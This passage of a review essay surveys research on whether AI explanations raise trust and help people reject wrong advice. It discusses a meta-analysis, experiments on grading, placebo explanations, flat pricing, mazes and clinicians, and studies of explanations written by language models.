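Of the survey's measures, understanding is the closest to opacity, and it is weakly linked to trust. But the questions about understanding concerned AI in general, such as whether people knew when an application used it, not why a particular model gave a particular output. The survey therefore neither shows nor rules out that opacity causes distrust.

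Other results suggest that opacity is not the main cause. People trusted AI in healthcare more than AI in hiring and promotion (52 percent versus 42 percent), although there is no obvious reason why they would understand a diagnostic model better. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, trust had mostly fallen by 2024, while people's average rating of their own knowledge of AI had not changed. Four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as reliability monitoring, human oversight and independent checks, none of which requires explaining individual outputs.

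There are two reasons for some caution about the large figure for laws and institutions. People who feel positive about AI may also think well of those who build and regulate it, so the link could partly reflect general goodwill. KPMG, a consulting firm that helped fund the survey, has an interest in the finding that good governance builds trust, although the university's researchers ran the study independently.

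### What 90 studies found

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. (The paper gives the figure as 0.194 elsewhere.) The abstract describes this correlation as "moderate", but on the scale Atf and Lewis use, correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 are weak.

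A correlation of 0.196 means that explainability accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust. If half of a group got explanations, and the correlation between getting one and trusting the system were 0.196, that half's trust ratings would be about 0.4 standard deviations higher on average. In a random pair with one person from each half, the person who saw explanations would report more trust about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if explanations had no effect. On Kizilcec's scale, which runs from 0 to 6, the difference in averages would be a little under half a point.

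The studies' results also varied a lot, and roughly 78 percent of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The estimated standard deviation of the true correlations is about 0.095. If they follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them lie between about zero and a little under 0.4, so explanation has almost no link with trust in some settings and twice the average link in others. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which people used a carbon footprint calculator. Details of the calculation hardly swayed them, and they trusted the tool largely because researchers, not a company, had made it.

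The average correlation is also hard to interpret as an effect of explanation. People who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand, and Atf and Lewis give no separate result for experiments that assigned explanations at random. They also count 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust through interviews and observation, and it is unclear how those studies produced a correlation. Experiments on particular explanations show more clearly when and why trust rises.

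### How much to disclose about a grade

Kizilcec got the idea for his experiment from a university class in which some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. Students calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but became upset again when they saw the original and adjusted grades side by side.

Kizilcec tested this with 103 people on an online course who had graded their own essays and received grades from other learners. An algorithm combined the other learners' grades and corrected for harsh or careless graders. He randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the results page. The shortest gave the grade and its source, the learner's peers. The middle version added that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for graders' bias and accuracy. The longest also showed the individual grades and how the algorithm had adjusted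 them. The table gives average trust. A grade counted as disappointing if it was more than two points below the grade the learner had given their own essay.

| Information on the page | Grade about as expected | Disappointing grade |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and individual grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Learners with disappointing grades had lower trust if they saw the shortest or longest page, but not if they saw the middle one. Kizilcec suggests that people accept a bad result more easily if they think the procedure was fair, and that the individual grades either confused learners or drew their attention back to the result. Disclosure had no overall effect on trust.

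Each figure comes from a small group, and Kizilcec compared satisfied with disappointed learners on each page but did not separately test the rise from 3.02 to 3.72. The middle version also named an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners could have understood. It may have worked mainly by reassuring learners that somebody had dealt with unfair grading. That reassurance was probably justified, because earlier research had found that such adjustments made peer grades about 30 percent more accurate.

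### Explanations with no content

A 1978 experiment suggests that people respond to the form of a reason as well as its content. In the study, by Ellen Langer and colleagues, an experimenter asked people at a library photocopier for permission to go ahead of them. When the experimenter had only a few pages to copy, 60 percent agreed to a request without a reason, and 94 percent agreed when the reason was being in a rush. Nearly as many, 93 percent, agreed when the reason was having to make copies, which applies to anyone using a photocopier.

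Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch despite her dislike. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain its recommendations were. The other ten saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

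| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The app was a mock-up, so almost everyone who saw either kind of explanation trusted an algorithm that did not exist. With ten people in each group, though, the difference in salads could easily be luck, because a gap of at least four between two such groups would arise by chance about 9 times in 100. The placebo also wasn't quite empty, because it told people that they would get the best result by following the recommendation. Eiband and colleagues propose that researchers compare real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation. Without a placebo group, researchers cannot tell whether people responded to what an explanation said or merely to getting one.

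Bad explanations don't always increase trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but untrue explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy if its explanations made little sense to them. Users can see at once that a classifier has highlighted the wrong part of a photograph, whereas an empty sentence about calories is hard to recognize as a fault in the app.

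### Accuracy against explanation

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied model quality and explanation quality separately. Participants sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted them again with a model's answers beside them. The model was right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time, and the worst version had been trained on data with the labels reversed. Some people saw no explanation, some saw the four words that most influenced the model, and some saw four words picked at random. The 286 people who completed the study properly then filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire.

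| Model's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and none of the explanations raised trust in any of the three models. People who used the best model without an explanation felt they understood it slightly better than those who saw highlighted words. Papenmeier and colleagues think the highlighted words clashed with people's own reasons for finding a tweet offensive. The result may not apply to credit scores or medical risks, because anyone can judge a tweet by reading it, while a loan officer has to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

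People also found the worst model much less predictable than the best, although the two were equally predictable. The worst model almost always gave the opposite answer from the best one, and a person who realised this could have been right 97 percent of the time by reversing its answers. The questions about predictability apparently measured whether people agreed with the model.

People's behaviour did not match their questionnaire answers. The experimenters counted how often people changed a correct answer to match a mistake by the model. With the most accurate model, people did this in 36 percent of the possible cases when they saw the influential words, 17 percent when they saw random words, and 6 percent when they saw none, yet those who saw none reported the most trust. Each person had at most one chance to make such a change, so a handful of people account for the difference, and Papenmeier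 and colleagues say that the measure needs more testing.

### When more trust is a benefit

Suppose a loan officer is right in 80 percent of cases on her own. Her bank gives her two models for different kinds of loan, each covering half her cases. One is right 90 percent of the time and the other 65 percent. She follows each model in a random 40 percent of its cases and uses her own judgment in the rest, so she gets 84 percent of decisions right with the better model and 74 percent with the worse one, an average of 79 percent.

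If explanations lead her to follow both models in 60 percent of cases, these figures become 86 and 71, and her average falls to 78.5. She trusts the models more, but her decisions are slightly worse. If explanations instead lead her to follow the better model in 60 percent of cases and the worse one in 20 percent, her average rises to 81.5. Her average reliance on the models is still 40 percent, so a researcher who looked only at that number would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

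An explanation should therefore widen the gap between people's trust in good models and their trust in bad ones. The fall in trust in the husky study was a success, and so is a fall in trust when people notice that a model is biased. Atf and Lewis quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who similarly argue that interpretable models may create distrust and are valuable because they let people decide whether to trust them.

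By this standard, the explanations in the tweet experiment did badly. Without them, people rated the model with 97 percent accuracy 0.4 points higher than the one with 76 percent accuracy. When people were shown the influential words, the gap was only 0.1 points. The groups were small, so this narrowing could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the words helped people tell a good model from a mediocre one.

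### Explaining an unfavourable court decision

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, some how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation. The results appear in a November 2026 ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. All three measures use seven-point scales.

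| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are large changes, although people who got an explanation were still more inclined to appeal than not. The researchers attribute 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanation and trust to respect, because people who got an explanation felt that the court was taking them seriously. A general description of the AI reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of its recommendation, even though only an explanation of the recommendation could help someone find a mistake in her own case. A placebo explanation might have worked nearly as well, but the press release mentions no group that received one.

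A lower intention to appeal is good only if the rulings are right. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, and 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, half of the 100 appeal, whether or not the ruling was sound, so judges reconsider 10 of the wrong rulings. If explanations dissuade a fifth of those who would have appealed, the court avoids 8 appeals against sound rulings, but 2 more wrong rulings stand. Explanations that helped people recognise mistakes would reduce appeals against sound rulings and increase appeals against wrong ones. The press release gives only average intentions, so readers can't tell which effect the explanations had. The EU's highest court based the right to an explanation on people's need to contest decisions, so a court that explained its AI to discourage appeals would be using explanation for nearly the opposite purpose.

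People may also react differently to a real loss than to an imagined one. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers have evaluated AI in the justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose real cases in the UK were decided with AI's help. There are also ways other than explanation to make such decisions more acceptable. People see judgments by machines as less fair than judgments by humans. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested another remedy, which is to leave the final decision to a person who has seen the algorithm's recommendation.

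### Trust from a tested record

People trust many devices they can't explain. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first but gradually stop worrying. Shen (2022) uses these examples in *Trust in AI* to argue that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient.

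In Shen's account, to trust a model is to expect it to meet a stated standard, which he calls a contract. A bank might require a model to make mistakes on no more than 7 percent of its own applicants. How far the bank should trust the model is then a probability:

$$P\bigl(S(f, T, D) = 1 \mid B\bigr)$$

$f$ is the model, $T$ is the task, and $D$ is the range of cases the model will face. $S$ equals 1 if the model meets the standard and 0 if it doesn't, and $B$ is the evidence about how the model behaves. (Shen's notation allows for several tasks at once.) The best evidence comes from running the model on cases drawn from $D$. If it makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 recent applicants, the bank can be fairly confident that the model's error rate is between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. If it makes 5 mistakes on 100 applicants, the rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent or slightly more, so the bank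 should test further. The bank can do all this without knowing anything about the model's weights, which is why Shen considers interpretability unnecessary.

Shen considers explanation insufficient because understanding how something works doesn't replace trying it. Programmers test complex software even after reading every line of the code, and regulators want trials of a new drug even when the theory behind it is good. His claim is about whether people can find out if a model deserves trust, and he accepts that good evidence won't necessarily make them trust it.

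A model's record, however, covers only the conditions of the test. Shen himself gives the example of early medical models that did well at the hospital that supplied their data but failed at another. Epic's sepsis model had the same problem at the University of Michigan. Being able to run a model at will is enough in principle, because a hospital could test it on any patient, but nobody has data on next year's patients or on a disease that hasn't appeared yet.

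An explanation can sometimes reveal a flaw that a model's track record doesn't. Shen mentions an image classifier that recognised chocolate sauce by the spoons in the picture. If every test photograph of sauce contains a spoon, and no other photograph does, the classifier will pass no matter how many photographs the testers use. But anyone who knows that it relies on spoons can predict that it will fail on sauce without one. Shen agrees that interpretability can greatly reduce the data people need in this way, and that it helps when people can't say exactly what they want from a model. He adds, however, that people then have to ask whether they can trust the explanation, and that a model simple enough to understand may be less reliable than a more complex one.

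This reply is a good reason to use explanations to decide what to test, but a weaker reason to show them to every user, because someone has to know that spoons are irrelevant and then test the model without them. Developers and hospitals can do that, but a refused loan applicant can't, because she sees the model's output only for her own case. She has to rely on an auditor or regulator who can run the model on thousands of applicants, and on the bank to have it retested when the model or the bank's customers change.

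## Controlled experiments on misuse: do explanations stop people following wrong advice?

Most explanations that researchers have tested do not stop people following wrong advice, and some make people follow it more often. The clearest exceptions are explanations that make checking the advice much easier than solving the problem alone. This evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know which advice is wrong, whereas a bank or hospital rarely knows that when it makes a decision.

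### How an experiment measures misuse

In a typical experiment, people judge a series of cases with known answers. One group decides alone, another sees a model's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. The experimenters include some wrong advice, either by choosing cases the model gets wrong or by making up its answers. They then count how often people accept the wrong advice.

That count can be misleading, because some people would have made the same mistake without any advice. Some experimenters therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, as in the tweet experiment, and count how often they change a right answer to match wrong advice. But committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice.

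The model also has to be about as accurate as the people it advises. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help, and found that the model had nearly always been more accurate than the people. In one, people alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1 percent of the time, the model 87.0 percent, and people with its help 74.6 percent. When the model is more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often, even an instruction to agree with everything, will raise their accuracy.

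### A one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see exactly how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which in its shortest version used only floor area and the number of bathrooms. Others saw the same predictions without the formula.

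The model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. The last flat in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model added $700,000 for two bathrooms that a buyer of such a small flat would hardly need. Anyone who read the formula could have predicted this. Yet among the 1,250 participants, those who saw the formula corrected the model's estimate less than those who did not. A second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

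The people who saw the short formula understood it well enough to guess the model's predictions better than anyone else, but this did not help them notice absurd predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the flat itself. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned of the model, and those who later saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as the others did.

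The fourth experiment tested this suspicion directly. Half of its 800 participants saw a red message saying that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, without this warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than those who did not. The warning was more useful than the formula because it led both groups to correct the model more, and it essentially removed the difference between them.

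The first experiment also shows that advice without any explanation can either help or mislead people. The model helped a great deal on ordinary flats, but for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced, people who had its help made larger errors than people who had no model. People seem to have started from the model's figure and adjusted it too little, whether or not it was sensible.

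The participants were laypeople who received a fixed payment, so they had no financial reason to look closely. The formula was very useful to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who read it to work out which flats the model would misprice. A developer looking for weaknesses has time to do that, but a person with a dozen prices to estimate may not.

### Reasons for right and wrong advice alike

Bansal and colleagues matched the model's accuracy to people's and recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. People who judged reviews earned five cents for each right answer and a bonus if they passed 90 percent, which they could not do by always copying the model.

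The comparison group saw the model's advice and its confidence. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. Those who saw the advice and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw the words LIME picked out as most influential were right 88 percent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

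This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved people's answers when the model was wrong. Most of the book reviews that the model got wrong were ones that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the model less after seeing several obvious mistakes.

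Better explanations did not stop people from following wrong recommendations. For the logic questions, the reasons for each correct answer came from a preparation book, and one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every incorrect answer. People who received a wrong recommendation therefore also received a competent argument for it. A reader can learn from such an argument how someone could defend an answer, but she still has to work out whether the answer is right.

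Doctors can make the same kind of error. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 457 American hospital clinicians, published in 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw predictions from an ordinary model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others, such as one biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

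Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of advice changed that figure by.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, which could easily be chance. Even a reduction of 7.2 points, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, would have removed less than two thirds of the harm. A heat map can show that a model is relying on an odd part of the image, but the clinician has to notice that, decide that it matters, and then make the diagnosis without the model.

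### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without thinking about them, one remedy is to make them think. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose ingredients to swap for ones with less carbohydrate. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

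People with these devices accepted less wrong advice than people who saw suggestions and explanations in the usual way. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding mental work. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a bank that chose its software by asking loan officers what they liked might reject the version that prevented the most mistakes.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the devices also made people reject more of the right advice. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applicants. If a forced pause leads an officer to reject 4 more of the 20 wrong recommendations but also 4 more of the 80 right ones, she makes as many mistakes as before.

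People who make their own decision before seeing a model's advice may still not read the explanation that comes with it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice from a model that was right in 11 of 15 cases, with or without an explanation, and then answered again. In some versions, the experimenters hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside one explanation, and 87 percent of the participants shown it did not follow it.

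Spillner and colleagues first took this as a sign that people were not trying. But those who decided quickly were about as accurate as those who took longer. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, and every participant who saw it had already given the answer the model then recommended. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the advice when it matched their own answer.

People save time by skipping explanations that seem to confirm what they already think, but doing so leaves mistakes they share with the model uncorrected. If the officer and the model are wrong about an applicant in the same way, no disagreement alerts her to the mistake, and she is least likely to read the explanation that might reveal it.

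When the advice contradicted people's first answers, longer explanations were more persuasive but not always more helpful. The 283 people in the analysis changed a wrong answer to match right advice 48 percent of the time, and a right answer to match wrong advice 34 percent of the time. For people with no experience of AI who read explanations in full sentences, the figures were 77 and 73 percent, so they followed the model nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right. People with experience of AI did better with the same texts, at 51 and 37 percent. Spillner and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and some groups were small.

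### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that accepting wrong advice is often a choice about effort. People can accept the advice, which takes almost no work, or engage with the problem by solving it alone or checking the advice. They weigh the likely benefit of each option against the effort it takes, not necessarily consciously. An explanation reduces misuse only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

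They set out the account in words, but a simple version in symbols shows how its parts fit together. Let $B$ be the value of a right answer to the person, $s$ the effort of solving the problem, $e$ the effort of checking the explanation, and $a$ the probability that the advice is right. Assume that checking always exposes wrong advice and that she then solves the problem correctly. Her three options are worth

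$$\text{accept: } aB \qquad \text{solve: } B - s \qquad \text{check: } B - e - (1-a)s$$

If she checks, she pays $e$ every time but pays $s$ only when the advice turns out to be wrong. Checking is better than accepting when

$$e < (1-a)(B - s)$$

Suppose a right answer is worth 50 cents to her and the model is right 80 percent of the time. The table gives the value of each option, in cents, for a maze with four possible exits. The figures for effort are invented.

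| | Effort to solve | Effort to check | Accept | Solve | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, route highlighted | 2 | 2 | 40 | 48 | 47.6 |
| Large maze, no explanation | 20 | – | 40 | 30 | – |
| Large maze, route in words | 20 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 31 |
| Large maze, route highlighted | 20 | 3 | 40 | 30 | 43 |

In the small maze, her best choice is to solve it herself, with or without the explanation. In the large maze, her best choice is to accept the advice without checking it, unless checking the explanation takes less than 6 cents' worth of effort. The highlighted route is that easy to check, but the written one is not.

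Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with 731 people and mazes of three sizes. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In the first study, 340 people solved mazes with or without the highlighted route. The route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones, with 50 squares on each side, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw it. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but did no better than the answer alone. When 114 people earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze, they also accepted fewer wrong answers.

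The experimenters then made the mistakes almost impossible to miss by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result is evidence against the idea that people defer to a machine even when they can plainly see that it is wrong. In a final study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations of harder mazes.

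This account helps explain the earlier failures. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that reading an argument for an answer to a comprehension question takes about as much work as reading the passage. The meal task had the same problem, because checking a list of ingredients and their nutrients is nearly as hard as judging the meal. Devices that force people to think also fit this account, because they prevent people from accepting advice without effort.

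However, mazes are unusually well suited to explanation. A person can confirm that the answer is right by checking that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and any crossing proves that the reasoning is wrong. Few explanations of real models can be checked this way. If a bank's model predicts a default and the explanation lists low income and high debt, the officer can confirm both facts and still not know whether the applicant will repay. Checking may take her little effort and still not expose an error, but the formula assumes this cannot happen.

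The inequality also implies that people have less reason to read explanations as models improve. If the model in the example were right 98 percent of the time, checking would be worthwhile only if it took less than 0.6 cents' worth of effort, a tenth of the earlier limit. People may therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain. Higher stakes should offset this, but only if the person checking bears the loss. An officer who fails to catch a wrongful refusal may lose nothing, even though the applicant loses a great deal.

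### Asking the model questions

A static explanation might fail because it does not answer the user's question. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave people several ways to explore a model's reasons. The 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right about seven of them.

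One group saw only the advice. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes to the applicant's details. Other groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat, one version of which kept returning to the three facts the person had named as most important. The last group typed questions to an assistant built on GPT-4, which ran the explanation tools and described the results.

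| | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Overall accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat about the person's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 assistant | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

People often abandoned a right answer after seeing wrong advice, even without an explanation, and every kind of explanation made this more common. People also tended to switch to right advice more often when it came with an explanation, although this increase was statistically significant only for the scripted chat. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. On average, people were less accurate than they would have been if they had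 accepted all the advice.

The GPT-4 group spent nearly three times as long on the study as those who saw only advice, so they were not short of engagement, yet they gave up more right answers. They were also worst at identifying which facts had mattered most to the model. He and colleagues think that fluent answers gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of understanding something better than one does. People could put effort into the conversation without checking the advice, and nothing in the conversation could show whether an applicant would repay. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the others, so its results need to be replicated.

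The chat about people's own reasons is a useful test of the idea behind cognitive forcing because it made people compare their thinking with the model's. It did no better than the ordinary chat. People in every group had also already committed to an answer, so committing alone did not protect them.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary prose, which may make mistakes easier to spot or more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check sources and notice contradictions without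 already knowing the answer.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the task. The participants were university students paid for each correct answer. In the first study, 27 of them solved visual puzzles by finding the missing picture in a grid of shapes. They were right 37.0 percent of the time alone and 49.8 percent after seeing an AI's answer. Also seeing an explanation, either a heat map or a text by a language model, raised only their confidence, and they were right 48.8 percent of the time.

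In a second study, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten puzzles. The AI was wrong on four, so each group that had its help received 80 wrong answers in total. The researchers counted how often students replaced a wrong answer with the right one. Students who read explanations written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this 13 times, the fewest of any group. Those who saw the probability that an AI assigned to each possible answer did it 30 times, the most of any group.

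The test across the four groups that had AI help fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), despite the apparently large difference. The probabilities also came from a different model, which made mistakes on a different set of puzzles. In addition, the measure requires people to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. Students without help solved only about a quarter of these puzzles, so many who recognized that the AI's answer was wrong may not have known what to answer instead. A list of probabilities suggests which answer to try next.

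The third study gave 80 students, split into four groups, logic questions from the law school test and advice from GPT-5 that was again wrong four times in ten. Here the model's explanations did best on every measure.

| | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Advice with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
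| Advice with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Advice with the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the model's explanations accepted more right advice and corrected more wrong advice than any other group. They were the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60 percent. Very few experiments have produced such appropriate reliance. Even so, this group left more than half of the model's wrong answers uncorrected.

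The difference between the tasks fits the account based on how much effort checking takes. A student can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but she has to turn words back into shapes to check a written account of a visual puzzle. Cohen and colleagues offer a similar explanation but say their studies can't confirm it, because the model, the quality of the explanations and the spread of the probabilities changed along with the task. On the logic questions, for instance, the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities were a poor warning of errors.

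The effort of checking an explanation doesn't fully account for why the model's explanations did better than the experts'. Cohen and colleagues took the expert explanations from an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, in which a researcher wrote an argument for each wrong answer. Someone deliberately defending a wrong answer may avoid its weak point, while a model that has reasoned badly may leave the faulty step visible. This is only a guess, and the result needs repeating with more than 20 people per group. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of errors, so one of them may be a mistake.

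In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) studied how easily people find a faulty step in a model's reasoning. They had GPT-5 write out its reasoning on problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in six formats, and planted a single error in some of the texts. Fifty people then looked for errors and said which format they preferred. The task did not depend on whether the texts described how the model really reached its answers. The table shows four of the formats.

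| Format | Preferred it overall | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Plain steps were the best format for finding errors, and the most popular format was one of the worst. People may like a plan because it makes reasoning look orderly, but a plan also adds text that can't contain calculation errors. Preferences were still partly reliable, since most people named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, and they did locate most of the errors in it.

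The false-alarm rates deserve less weight because each person judged each format only once. That gave at most 50 judgments per format, and only some were of correct texts. Rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent would result from two false alarms in 26 judgments and five in 24. People also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. Someone who had just read a correct solution could use it to find the mistake in the next one, which isn't possible with a single answer from a chatbot.

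### What kinds of mistake an explanation exposes

An explanation helps people catch a mistake when it contains something they can check against the case and that would look different if the advice were wrong. Examples include a route that passes through a wall, a faulty step in an argument, and a source that does not support the claim. A list of influential words usually doesn't help, because a model can produce one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

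Whether an explanation helps a loan officer therefore depends largely on why the score is wrong. If someone typed an applicant's income as £3,000 instead of £30,000, an explanation that shows the £3,000 figure lets her catch the mistake by checking a payslip. A bar showing only that income lowered the score would be accurate but much less useful. If the applicant starts a better job next month and the model has no data on it, no list of reasons will include the job, though a list of everything the model uses might remind her that it is missing. If the model gives debt too much weight, she has nothing to check the explanation against, because only the repayment records of many borrowers could reveal the error.

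She also has to check the explanation at the right moment. If a bank asked her to read every explanation from an accurate model, nearly all of that reading would be wasted, and she would probably stop. The warning about unusual flats suggests using software to pick out the cases where the model is most likely to fail and asking her to examine those. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the puzzle experiment would have been 69.5 percent if people had accepted the AI's answer whenever its leading probability was well ahead of the next, and kept their own answer otherwise. The same people reached 60.5 percent when they decided for themselves whether to follow the AI. The calculation reused existing answers, and nobody has yet tested the rule on a new group. The rule would also miss any mistake that the model makes with high confidence.

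## Pooled analyses: do explanations improve decisions overall?

On average, people make only slightly more accurate decisions when a model's advice comes with an explanation than when the same advice comes without one. In the more careful experiments, the gain is too small to distinguish from zero. The average comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments and give more weight to the more precise ones.

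Because experiments score people in different ways, analysts first convert every result to a common scale, the standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means one group's average accuracy was 5 percentage points higher than the other's.

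### What an explanation adds to advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. In all of them, people chose from a fixed set of answers, such as whether or not a borrower would repay. Some experiments compared explained advice with no advice, and some compared it with unexplained advice.

| People who got explained advice, compared with | Participants | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval |
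|---|---|---|---|
| People who got no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
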